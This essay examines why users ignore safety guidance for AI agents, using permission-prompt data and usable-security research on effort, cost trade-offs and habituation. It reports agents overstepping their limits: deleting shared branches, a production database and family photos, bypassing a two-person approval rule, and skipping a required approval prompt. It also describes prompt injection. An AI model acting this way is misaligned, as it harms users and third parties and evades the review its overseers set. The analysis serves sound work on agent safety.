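# Why users ignore safety guidance for AI agents, and what usable security research predicts

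## What agent safety guidance asks of users and what they do

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages or buying things, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Companies that make agents and government cybersecurity agencies publish safety guidance for the people who run them. Most of the advice is to read what the agent asks to do, limit its access and keep it in a confined environment, but many users do not follow it.

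Researchers in usable security, which covers how people deal with passwords, warnings and permission requests in practice, have studied a similar problem for years. People click through browser warnings, grant phone apps whatever permissions they request and forget their phishing training. Researchers have attributed this to the effort of following the advice, the dulling effect of repetition, the rarity of real danger, and mistaken ideas about the threat. Any of these could apply to agents, and working out which ones do requires knowing what agent users see on their screens and how they respond.

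### A coding task and an email task, from request to result

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that works on software from a terminal or a code editor. Suppose a user types "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work on a code base, and some exist only on the user's machine while others are on a server that colleagues share. The language model inside the agent can act on files only through tool calls. Each tool call is a request for the surrounding software to carry out one action, such as running a command that lists the branches. The software runs the command and returns the output to the model, which writes the next tool call, and so on until the task is finished.

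This request comes from the incident log behind Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may only have meant the local copies. An action like this, which goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised, is overreach, and it can happen without an attacker. The other common worry is prompt injection, where someone tries to turn the agent against its user by hiding instructions in content the agent reads.

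The settings determine what happens between the delete command and the deletion. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, though Anthropic lets a built-in set of read-only commands run without one. The user can refuse, approve once, or approve from then on. The last option creates an allow-rule, a saved setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. These rules match the text of a command, so they can allow more than the user intended. For example, a user who got tired of confirming ordinary uploads and saved a rule for everything that starts with `git push` has also allowed the deletion of branches on the server, because the usual command for that starts with the same two words.

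A sandbox enforces limits on which files, programs and networks an agent's commands can reach, whatever the user clicked. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, confines commands to the current project folder and blocks network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Deleting a branch on a server needs the network, so Codex would have to ask first. But if the user has already opened the network to that server, the sandbox won't stop the deletion.

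Bypass mode turns off permission prompts, so the delete command runs immediately. The first time a user enters this mode, Claude Code displays a warning in which they accept responsibility for unchecked actions. Later sessions skip the warning. Anthropic keeps a few safeguards even in this mode, such as a prompt before a command that would wipe the home directory. The equivalent flag in Codex, `--yolo` for short, removes the sandbox as well as the prompts.

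Michael and Roesner (2026) tested the email task in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They connected chatbots to a Gmail account created for the experiment, asked each to draft and send an email, and repeated the request under every available permission setting. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had three settings for each kind of action: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", Claude created the draft without the expected prompt. According to the browser's log, it had tagged the tool call as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose this setting to review every request would not have seen this one.

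In ordinary chat, ChatGPT asked users to approve every action that a permission covered, and they could not grant approval in advance. In agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, Michael and Roesner found no permission settings, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking.

### The advice and what it costs to follow

Anthropic tells Claude Code users to review suggested commands before approving them, to verify changes to critical files, and to run scripts and tool calls in virtual machines (simulated computers isolated from the real one), especially when outside web services are involved. A June 2026 version of its advice on sensitive code also recommends using separate permission settings for each project and auditing them regularly. Anthropic restricts bypass mode to isolated environments without internet access. OpenAI builds more of its advice into the default settings, which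 turn the network off and limit writing to one folder. It then asks users to be careful about loosening those settings, to treat web results as untrusted, and to monitor the agent if they run it with full access inside a container.

Government advice is broader. On 11 August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, responded to a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The agency told individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to review, approve and monitor their actions. Three months earlier, the agency and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had published longer guidance for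 organisations. It calls for least privilege (only the access the task needs), isolation, a separate identity for each agent, human approval of high-impact actions and continuous monitoring.

The British partner, the National Cyber Security Centre, also wants temporary credentials to replace long-lived ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the centre's interim advice of August 2026 is to always run agents in a sandbox.

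Put together, this makes five requests, and they recur at very different rates.

| Advice | What the user has to do | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read each request | Work out what a command or message would do and whether the task needs it | At every permission prompt |
| Grant least access | Choose folders, accounts and permitted actions; widen them when the agent gets stuck, and narrow them again afterwards | At each new task or connection, plus audits |
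| Use a sandbox or separate accounts | Set up a container, virtual machine or second account | Once per machine or project, then whenever a task needs something outside it |
| Keep secrets away | Move passwords and keys out of the agent's reach, or issue temporary ones | At set-up and with each new credential |
| Watch the agent | Follow its activity and be ready to step in | For as long as it runs |

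Reading a single request takes little effort, but reading every request is probably the most demanding item for anyone who uses an agent all day. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, note that one coding request, such as "refactor the authentication module", can set off dozens of prompts. A sandbox needs work after it is set up. Anthropic describes its own as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Watching the agent takes the most effort of all if taken literally, since an agent saves no labour if someone has to sit and watch it. Using agents only for low-risk tasks takes no effort per session, but it rules out much of what people want agents for.

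Some of the advice also conflicts. In its security documentation, Anthropic asks users to review commands but also offers allow-rules for frequent safe commands, under the heading "prompt fatigue mitigation". The six agencies ask for continuous monitoring but concede that agents can outpace human monitoring. Other advice is almost impossible to follow. Auditing permissions is of limited use if the user cannot revoke them, and Michael and Roesner found that once Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the user could not withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session regained it when reopened.

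### What the products offer

Wang and colleagues checked which kinds of user-facing security controls 21 agent products offered as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set which folders, services or networks the agent could reach. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked. Fourteen accepted written policies, which are often plain-language instructions in a project file that the agent's own model has to interpret and obey. None let users label data sources as trusted or untrusted, and none automatically checked each action against the user's original request, which Wang and colleagues call intent anchoring.

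That last zero is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic had described the month before. Auto mode is a form of automatic review in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions in place of the user, partly by judging whether the user authorised them. The other counts are more informative here because they show that most products depend on users for security, either through settings chosen beforehand or through answers given on the spot.

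Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents with 21 proposals, nearly all from academic papers, for letting users set an agent's permissions. Twelve of the proposals reduce the work of specifying permissions, six by accepting rules in ordinary language and five by predicting the rules from the task or its context. Only three proposals rely on asking the user while the agent works, whereas four of the five commercial agents asked at least some of the time. When the commercial agents did not ask, they tended either to use automatic review that users could barely see or control, or to offer no permission settings at all.

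None of the 21 proposals fully combined low effort for the user, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement, so companies had no finished design to adopt. The commercial agents were better than the proposals in one respect, because most let users change permissions later and only six of the proposals clearly did. The commercial findings are based on outside observation of closed products in May and June 2026, and some details have probably changed since.

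### What Claude Code users do

Anthropic reported in March 2026, from its own product data, that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, put the rate at 97%. Anthropic did not report how many users or what period either figure covers, so the difference could reflect a change in behaviour or only in the sample. In both accounts, Anthropic also argues for moving users from prompts to automatic review. A high approval rate supports that argument, which is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's interpretation of the numbers, though not to doubt the numbers themselves. Both figures predate 14 August 2026, when auto mode started to become the default.

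The August account contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude presents them for approval, about thirteen times the rejection rate for permission prompts. This is decent evidence that Claude Code users don't just accept whatever appears. It is weaker evidence that they neglect permission prompts, because the two dialogs serve different purposes. A plan describes the whole task in readable prose, and users often reject one just to edit it, by choosing ["No, keep planning"]() and then telling Claude what to change.

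As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule by hand for Bash, the program that executes typed commands, so that they would see fewer prompts. The share of users with a hand-made rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which run whatever code they receive. A Python script can delete or upload files just as a Bash command can, and Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as practically equivalent. If the 5% and 43% figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

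Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash prompt. That figure includes both people who once silenced the prompt for a test command and people who always run the agent in bypass mode. 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, though a minority of heavy users could account for many of them. More importantly, Anthropic's guidance permits bypass mode inside an isolated container, and the company does not report how many of these sessions ran in one. The share of sessions that began in bypass mode against the advice is therefore at most 25%, and might be well below that.

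These habits also distort the approval rate, which counts only the prompts that users see. People who work in bypass mode see almost none, so they barely affect the rate, and an allow-rule removes the requests its owner would have approved anyway. Both effects should make the approval rate lower than it would be if every action produced a prompt.

### Five things that "ignoring" can mean

Return to the user who asked for a clean-up and now faces a prompt to delete branches on the shared server. The user approves. There are at least five ways to get there:

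- The user did not notice. A finger pressed the key before the eyes reached the command, or the prompt looked like the thirty before it.
- The user read the command and did not understand it, perhaps not knowing that it affects the server and not only the local machine. Some of those Python rules may have the same origin.
- The user understood the command and did not believe in the danger, because the agent has always picked the right files so far.
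- The user accepted that something could go wrong and judged that checking forty branch names was not worth the effort, given that a colleague probably has a copy. This may even be a sound judgement.
- The branches were dead, the user wanted them gone from the server, and approving was correct.

Users who correctly approve a prompt are not ignoring anything, and this is probably by far the most common case. Anthropic says that most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands, but argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users click reflexively. The term "approval fatigue", commonly used for careless approval after many prompts, does little to distinguish the remaining cases, because it covers both users who no longer notice the prompts and users who have decided the prompts are not worth reading.

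The product's log records the same event in all five cases, so the total is a poor measure of how carefully users review prompts. Suppose 5 of 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions. A careful user rejects those 5, plus 25 safe ones for unrelated reasons, such as a change of mind about the task. A careless user also rejects 30 prompts, but all of them are safe, and the 5 harmful actions go through. Both users have an approval rate of 97%, but their catch rates (the share of harmful actions they stop) are 100% and 0%.

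In general, if $h$ is the share of prompts that are for harmful actions, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the share of safe actions that the user rejects anyway, the approval rate is

$$A = 1 - \left[\,h\,c + (1-h)\,f\,\right]$$

If $f$ is fixed, replacing a perfect reviewer with a useless one changes $A$ by only $h$. With 5 harmful prompts in 1,000, that is half a percentage point, and a small change in how often people reject safe actions would have a larger effect. So a change in $A$, such as the rise from 93% to 97%, does not show whether users became more or less careful.

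Measuring the catch rate requires prompts that the researcher already knows to be harmful, so Anthropic showed a planted one to each of 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved it. A low catch rate rules out only the explanation that the approvals were correct, so four others remain possible. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask people afterwards what the command would have done and how likely they thought it was to go wrong, or make checking easier and see whether they check more. The explanation matters to anyone trying to change the behaviour, because a more conspicuous prompt might help someone who failed to notice but gives someone who read the command and trusts the agent no new reason to refuse.

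## When following the advice costs more than it saves

Some users, like the one who skipped the forty branch names, approve a prompt without checking it because checking does not seem worth the effort. If they are right, they will start checking only when it takes less effort or catches more problems.

### Herley's argument

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that people who reject security advice are behaving rationally. The advice is meant to protect them from direct losses, such as stolen money. Following it takes everyone effort every day, but it benefits only the few whom an attack would otherwise have hit. Herley treats this effort as an externality, meaning a burden that an activity places on people other than those who profit from it, because criminals make all the checking necessary and do none of it.

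Suppose that a fraction $p$ of users suffers harm $H$ from some attack each year, and that a piece of advice lowers that fraction by $\Delta p$. According to Herley, advisers usually ask only whether $\Delta p$ is positive, but he wants the advice to cost each user less than $\Delta p \times H$. He also uses a cruder test that doesn't require knowing how effective the advice is. No advice can prevent more than all the existing harm, $p \times H$, so advice that costs each user more than this isn't worth following even if it works perfectly.

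Both tests need a price for users' time. Herley took the 180 million American adults then online and valued an hour of each at twice the minimum wage of $7.25. An hour of everyone's time is then worth $2.6 billion, and a minute a day comes to

$$180{,}000{,}000 \times \$14.50 \times \frac{365}{60} \approx \$15.9 \text{ billion a year}$$

Herley compared the time users spend checking web addresses with the harm from phishing. The standard advice was to inspect the address before typing a password, but the checks grew more complicated. Users first had to distrust numeric addresses, then misspelled company names, then correct names in the wrong part of the address. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting it out. That averages 2.2 minutes per user per year, while reading addresses for a minute a day would take 365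 minutes, or 164 times as long. The clean-up time was worth $96 million a year. Direct losses were about $60 million, most of which banks absorbed.

The minute a day is an assumption, but the conclusion barely depends on it. At the wage Herley uses, the clean-up time and direct losses together are worth about 3.6 minutes per user per year, or 0.6 seconds a day, which is less time than anyone needs to inspect web addresses.

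A more serious problem is that Herley measured the harm in a world where some people already checked addresses. If they all stopped, phishing would be more profitable and probably more common. So the existing harm limits what additional advice could achieve, but not the value of the care people already take.

The arithmetic is also weak evidence of users' motives. It shows that reading addresses wasn't worth the average user's time. Herley infers that users ignored the advice because they had judged it not worth the effort, but someone who had never noticed the address bar would have behaved the same way.

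### A limited budget for effort

Asking people gives better evidence about their motives. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves, along with those they perceived for the company. The researchers proposed that each person has a limited budget of effort for security, which managers should treat like a financial budget. In later slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse adds that the burden users perceive matters more than the burden an observer would measure, and that it accumulates from one task to the next. A user may therefore ignore a request because of the effort that earlier requests required.

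Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common this mechanism is. *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) drew on 126 interviews at an energy company and 1,256 survey responses. In the interview analysis, half of the employees had shared passwords so that colleagues could get into a system quickly, and 53% had put data they considered sensitive on personal, unencrypted USB drives. One survey question described a group nearing a deadline in which some members could not open the files they needed, and correcting their access would take about a week. The most popular solution, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to the whole group, even though the people who chose it rated it the second riskiest of the four options. In their comments, most respondents described missing the deadline as certain and severe, and the security risk as only possible.

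These employees recognised the danger and went ahead, as the cost explanation predicts. People may rationalise their choices afterwards, but the situation closely resembles a permission prompt, where the agent has stopped, the work is on hold, and the harm is only a possibility.

Safety guidance for agents also competes with other security advice for users' effort. Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, found 374 distinct pieces of advice for ordinary users and asked 41 security professionals to rate them. The professionals considered 89% of the advice effective and, between them, placed 118 different items among the top five things a user should do. Part of that spread probably comes from the method, since each professional rated only some of the items and never had to rank the full list. Ordinary users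 named 146 items as top-three priorities, and their priorities bore little relation to the professionals'. A user who can take only five precautions therefore gets almost no help in choosing them.

Permission prompts may also draw on the same limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer with a fixed supply of attention and finds that sending more actions for review can make the outcome less safe, because the reviewer uses up attention on routine questions and has too little left for the dangerous one. The result comes from a model, with no human reviewers, but if it holds for people, reading a harmless prompt makes them read the next one slightly less carefully.

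### The break-even point for one prompt

Herley's test can be adapted to a single permission prompt. Let $p$ now be the chance that the proposed action is harmful, $d$ the chance that reading the prompt catches it, $L$ the loss if it goes through, and $c$ the cost of reading. A user who approves without reading loses $p \times L$ on average. A user who reads pays $c$ and still loses $p \times (1-d) \times L$ to the harmful actions that reading misses. Reading is cheaper when

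$$c + p(1-d)L < pL, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose reading a prompt takes 10 seconds, the user's time is worth $60 an hour, and a harmful action costs $5,000. Reading each prompt then costs about 17 cents. If reading always catches the harmful action, it saves more than it costs when more than 1 prompt in 30,000 involves a harmful action. For someone who sees 100 prompts a day, that threshold is one harmful action in 300 working days.

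Users who read a prompt do not always catch the harmful action, however. In Anthropic's planted-prompt test, the catch rate was 13.6%. With $d$ at 0.136 and everything else unchanged, reading is worthwhile only if more than 1 prompt in about 4,100 is harmful, or about one every 41 working days at 100 prompts a day.

This second figure combines the catch rate of a hurried reader with the reading time of a careful one, so it probably makes reading look less worthwhile than it is. A glance might take 2 seconds and cost about 3 cents. If glancing catches 13.6% of harmful actions, it breaks even when about 1 in 20,400 actions is harmful, not far from the careful reader's 1 in 30,000. Whether reading is worth the time depends on how much harm the user catches per second, so a low catch rate alone doesn't make it a waste.

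The same calculation applies to reading a prompt carefully instead of glancing at it. A perfect 10-second reading takes 8 seconds longer than a 2-second glance and catches the 86.4% of harmful actions that the glance misses. The extra time is worthwhile if more than 1 prompt in about 32,400 is harmful, so on these assumptions anyone who has reason to glance has reason to read carefully. But if careful reading catches only 30% of harmful actions, because the prompt shows a command and not its effects, the extra 8 seconds are worthwhile only if more than 1 prompt in about 6,150 is harmful.

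The formula ignores the cost of refusing a safe action by mistake. It also treats every prompt as equally risky, whereas a user can often skip reviewing a request to run tests but stop to review one to delete something. Finally, it treats actions as independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar trade-off, but in its model an unreviewed mistake makes later unreviewed actions more harmful. Without this effect, the best policy would be to review every action if the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. The effect can make it best to review only some actions. In one worked case, where the expected harm is about a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review roughly a fifth of them.

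### What the incident records can and cannot supply

The term that matters most, $p$, is also the least known. Two collections of incidents look as though they might supply it.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing file access from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from issue pages where users report software faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. They left out duplicates and cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action. The reports covered 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

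These reports don't give a rate of harm because nobody counted the prompts or sessions in which nothing went wrong. People who lose an hour's work rarely write a public report about it, so 158 incidents in two years, among millions of coding agent users, don't show that $p$ is tiny. Users also can't report harm they haven't noticed. Among the reports and attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell what the user knew, 10% of users noticed the harm late and 8% never did.

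The causes are equally hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues identified user review as a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, or 28% of all the reports, the user had let actions run without a prompt. By comparison, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The two figures cover different products and periods, so comparing them doesn't show whether bypass mode is harmful.

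The larger collection is broader in scope. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) selected 695 incidents from 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents. In each, a deployed agent had failed someone who used or encountered it. Their definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants, and they classed 453 of the incidents as low-autonomy, meaning a person was involved at each step, so many have little to do with tool calls. They state that their counts describe what became public, not how often failures occur. When they checked a sample of the records their search had passed over, 8.2% qualified, so the public record contains more cases than they collected.

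Anthropic's data from real sessions comes closer. Among manually approved sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But Anthropic doesn't say what fraction of all sessions these make up. The figure is also a rate per session, and each session may contain hundreds of prompts.

The two collections are more useful for $L$ because they show how widely losses vary. Wang, Xiao and colleagues include a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for about $31 when its user had only asked where to find cheap ones. They also include a trading agent that an attacker induced to send about $106,200 in cryptocurrency. The table applies the 10-second reading time to losses of these sizes.

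| Loss if the action goes through | Break-even if reading always catches it | Break-even if reading catches 13.6% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $31 | 1 prompt in 186 | 1 in 25 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 4,100 |
| $106,200 | 1 in 637,000 | 1 in 87,000 |

With a range this wide, no single rule about reading prompts suits everyone. Whether the damage can be undone also matters a great deal. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine this, 31% were easy to reverse, often with one command in a version-control system, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were at least partly unrecoverable. The same deletion may mean an $L$ of two minutes' work for a user with a backup and several months' work for a user without one.

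### What users gain by skipping review

The cost $c$ has so far covered only reading time. A prompt also stops the agent until the user answers, even if the user has gone to do something else. This interruption happens whether or not the user reads the text, so it is a reason to avoid prompts by turning on bypass mode or automatic review, but not a reason to skip reading a prompt already on the screen.

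Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted automatic review, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for merging). If the whole difference came from removing prompts, and 25% more pull requests meant 25% more useful work, someone paid $60 an hour would gain $120 worth of work in an eight-hour day. Spread over 100 prompts, that is $1.20 each, seven times the cost of reading one. If each harmful action caused a $5,000 loss, prompts would be worthwhile only if more than about 1 in 4,200 were for a harmful action and the user caught every one. If the user caught only 13.6% of them, more than about 1 in 570 prompts would have to be for a harmful action.

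The true gain is probably smaller. People who switch to automatic review probably already gave agents the most work, and they might have shipped more under any setting. Anthropic, which is promoting the feature, doesn't describe how it made the comparison or adjusted for such differences. Pull requests also vary in size and value, and an agent that runs without stopping may produce more small ones. Still, even if automatic review caused only a fifth of the difference, the gain would be 24 cents a prompt, more than the 17 cents of reading time. Interruption could easily be the larger part of what users are trying to avoid.

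The comparison doesn't measure the gain from having no review, because a second model was still checking the actions. For a user choosing between prompts and automatic review, the only relevant harm is what a human would catch and the second model would miss.

### How closely choices follow costs and risks

The cost explanation can be right only if people's choices respond to costs and risks. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested this with real money. They gave 150 online workers simulated bank accounts, and each worker could finish with up to $5 by logging in regularly for five days. A script "hacked" some accounts at random and emptied them. Participants knew their chance of being hacked (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much protection two-factor authentication would give them (50% or 90%). If they turned it on, they had to enter a code sent by text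 message at every login.

The researchers timed the logins, valued the time at an estimated wage of $4.97 an hour, and calculated which choice had the higher expected return. In the first round, 48% of participants made that choice. When participants were invited to play again with newly assigned risks, 58% made the better choice.

Since there were only two options, 48% is no better than tossing a coin. In the first round, 67% of participants accepted the codes in the lowest-risk settings, where they were never worth using, and 63% accepted them in the highest-risk settings, where they always were. In the second round, acceptance was 54% in the lowest-risk settings and 75% in the highest. Using a statistical model that accounts for the other conditions, the researchers found some response to the stated risk in the first round as well.

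This supports a weaker version of Herley's claim. People's choices respond to costs and risks, more so once they have experience of the task, but only loosely. The strongest predictor of a second-round choice was the participant's first-round choice, which alone explained about 35% of the variation. At low risk, people took on too much protection, contrary to what Herley would predict. That could be because the offer appeared once, at sign-up, with its benefit stated as a percentage, whereas agent users are offered protection dozens of times a day and never see the odds. Participants also had only $5 at stake, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a mistake could get them fired.

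Evidence from agent users also casts doubt on the cost explanation. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than a preference for less review. Fatigue and deadlines could be treated as costs that raise $c$, which is fair for a user who is up against a deadline and decides to take the risk. It is less convincing for a user who has stopped noticing the prompts, because someone who doesn't look can't weigh anything. If every lapse of attention counts as a cost, no behaviour could contradict the explanation.

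### Rare ruin and other people's losses

A correct average can still mislead the person who relies on it. Suppose that 99 in 100 harmful actions cost $500 each and the other costs $1 million. The average loss is about $10,500, but after 50 harmful actions, a user has a 60% chance of having seen only $500 losses. That user would reasonably estimate $L$ at $500, about a twentieth of the true average.

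Herley objects that security advisers make the opposite mistake. They quote the worst case, which for phishing is about 270 times the average harm per user, and are then surprised when users ignore them. He is right that a worst case should be multiplied by its probability, but phishing losses were unusually limited. American rules capped a bank customer's liability at $50 if the customer reported the theft within two days, and much of the remaining loss was time on the phone. Agents can destroy things that no bank will refund. Among the cases Wang, Xiao and colleagues collected, a desktop agent removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs, and a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. People who could not absorb such a loss have good reason to give up more than its expected value to avoid it, as they do when they buy insurance.

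The other difficulty is that the person who reads the prompt often doesn't bear the loss. Suppose an action would do $50,000 of damage to an employer and its customers, but the employee who approves it expects only $500 worth of trouble. If reading a prompt takes 10 seconds and always catches a harmful action, reading is worthwhile for the employee when more than 1 prompt in 3,000 is harmful. Counting everyone's losses, the threshold is 1 in 300,000. At any rate between the two, skipping the prompt is rational for the employee but causes a net loss overall. In the situation Herley described, users supplied the effort and banks absorbed most of the losses. He could set that aside because phishing losses were small compared with the effort, even after adding the banks' share. Nobody knows whether the losses from agents are also small compared with the effort.

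The losses can also reach people who never chose to use an agent. In 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The engineer may have saved some effort by not supervising Kiro more closely, but the customers who lost the service had no part in that decision.

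Research on office workers suggests that punishing careless approvals would achieve little. Kirlappos and colleagues found that companies reward productivity, rarely carry out their threats of punishment, and leave employees to resolve conflicts between productivity and security. They mention one company whose published rules would have required it to dismiss half its workforce every month. An employer that wants its staff to read prompts would do better to count the reading as work and allow time for it, since the employer bears most of the losses.

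Safety guidance would also have to specify which prompts are worth the user's time. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson estimated the effect of offering two-factor authentication to workers on an online platform, using measured login times and risk levels they acknowledged were somewhat arbitrary. They estimated a net loss of $126 a week per 1,000 workers if everyone used it, but a net gain of $96 if only those with enough at stake did. Anthropic's advice has moved in this direction. It makes automatic review the default but still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, where $L$ is large and prompts are few enough to read.

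## Habituation and the falling attention to repeated prompts

Users can decide whether a prompt is worth reading only if they notice it. Research on habituation suggests that people who have seen a message many times often stop noticing it, without deciding to ignore it.

### What repetition does to attention

Habituation is a decline in response caused by repeated exposure to a stimulus. Someone who moves next to a railway line notices every train in the first week and hardly any by the second month. According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), the brain forms a model of a stimulus at the first exposure and automatically compares later stimuli with it. If they match, and nothing important followed the earlier ones, the response weakens. A stimulus that doesn't match gets full attention again.

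If this account is right, the response should also partly recover after a rest, because the model fades while the stimulus is absent, as other memories do. The weakened response should spread to things that look similar, even ones the person has never seen, because the match doesn't have to be exact.

Habituation can look much like tiredness, but a tired person responds weakly to everything, while a habituated person still reacts to something new. Habituation also differs from a reasoned decision not to read, because it is involuntary and people are often unaware of it. People who have decided not to read can explain why, and they will probably start reading when the stakes rise. Habit is different again. It is a learned action that follows a cue, such as pressing Enter whenever a box appears. A prompt in a new colour might regain a habituated user's attention, but a user with the habit may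 already have pressed the key.

### Five days in a scanner and three weeks on a phone

Many early studies only inferred habituation, assuming that participants who ignored a warning had seen too many like it. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, measured it more directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time participants saw a warning and kept falling with later exposures. It fell less when the warning's appearance varied.

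In earlier imaging work, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found a similar drop for pictures of ordinary software, although the drop for security warnings was larger. They concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness. This goes slightly beyond what a scan can show, because activity would also fall in someone who had taken in everything in the picture and had no reason to study it again.

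Vance and colleagues studied habituation over five days, scanning 15 people at the same time each day and tracking their eye movements. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times in the same form, another 20 in four different forms, and 100 images of ordinary software. They saw each image for three seconds and rated how severe the warnings were. Twenty of the software images were new each day to check for tiredness, because tired participants would have responded less to those as well.

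The average number of fixations (points where the eye rests) per image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, the number fell by about a quarter of a fixation with each repetition of a warning, or roughly 0.76 over the four showings. It rose by about 0.37 overnight, recovering around half of the day's loss. The scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth.

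None of this shows that habituation makes people less safe, since a user could recognise a warning at a glance and still make the right choice. To test whether it does, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told students that it had no connection to the research team. Every weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps, and the store listed each app's permissions before installation. Four permissions were forbidden, including deleting the user's photos and charging the user's credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on these four and were told that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many apps that requested them.

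The 102 students who took part for at least seven days saw an average of fewer than five permission warnings a day. They refused 87% of the risky apps at the start, but by the end, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%.

The quiz makes misunderstanding an unlikely cause. Afterwards, students still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones. But installing a risky app never had bad consequences, so students may have learned that ignoring the warnings did no harm.

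A second group helps separate the two explanations. The researchers randomly assigned 47 of the 102 students to warnings whose appearance kept changing. These students also suffered no harm from risky apps and had as much time to get bored with the study, yet their refusal rate fell only from 87% to 76%. So of the 32 points lost by the group with unchanging warnings, about 21 probably came from the repeated appearance. The other 11 could come from slower habituation, learning that nothing bad happened, or both.

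The phone data also gave some evidence of recovery. After a break of at least a day, the estimated odds of refusing a risky app were about 2.2 times as high, although this result was only just statistically significant.

### From ordinary notifications to security warnings

People see far more routine notifications than security warnings. If habituation spreads between messages that look alike, someone could tune out a warning the first time it appears. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 600 online workers, who had ten seconds to sort each picture of Batman as a cartoon or a photograph. After each picture, a box reported their score, and they had to click "continue". Each participant saw one security warning, which appeared to be triggered by an outside website. It replaced the score box after either the first picture or the fifteenth, by which point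 participants had dismissed 14 score boxes.

The warning most similar to the score box was a website's request for the user's location. The odds reported by Vance and colleagues imply that about 25% of participants accepted it when it came first, and about 46% when it came after 14 score boxes. For a request to install a browser add-on, which looked somewhat less similar, acceptance rose from about 25% to 39%. The researchers found no significant change for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet with embedded code.

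To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck in place of a warning. Participants responded to the duck at about the same speed whether it came first or fifteenth, but they answered the location request about 1.1 seconds faster when it came later. This is good evidence against tiredness, though the researchers acknowledge that participants might also have learned where to click or become absorbed in the task.

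The link to visual similarity is less certain, because the four messages called for different responses as well as looking different. A cleaner test would show the same warning in two designs. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) report two field experiments and another imaging experiment in *The Fog of Warnings*, a longer study under the same main title. They conclude that habituation spreads less from notifications to warnings when warnings look different or require a different kind of response. They also argue that this spread is unconscious, so it can happen even in people who can tell the two apart.

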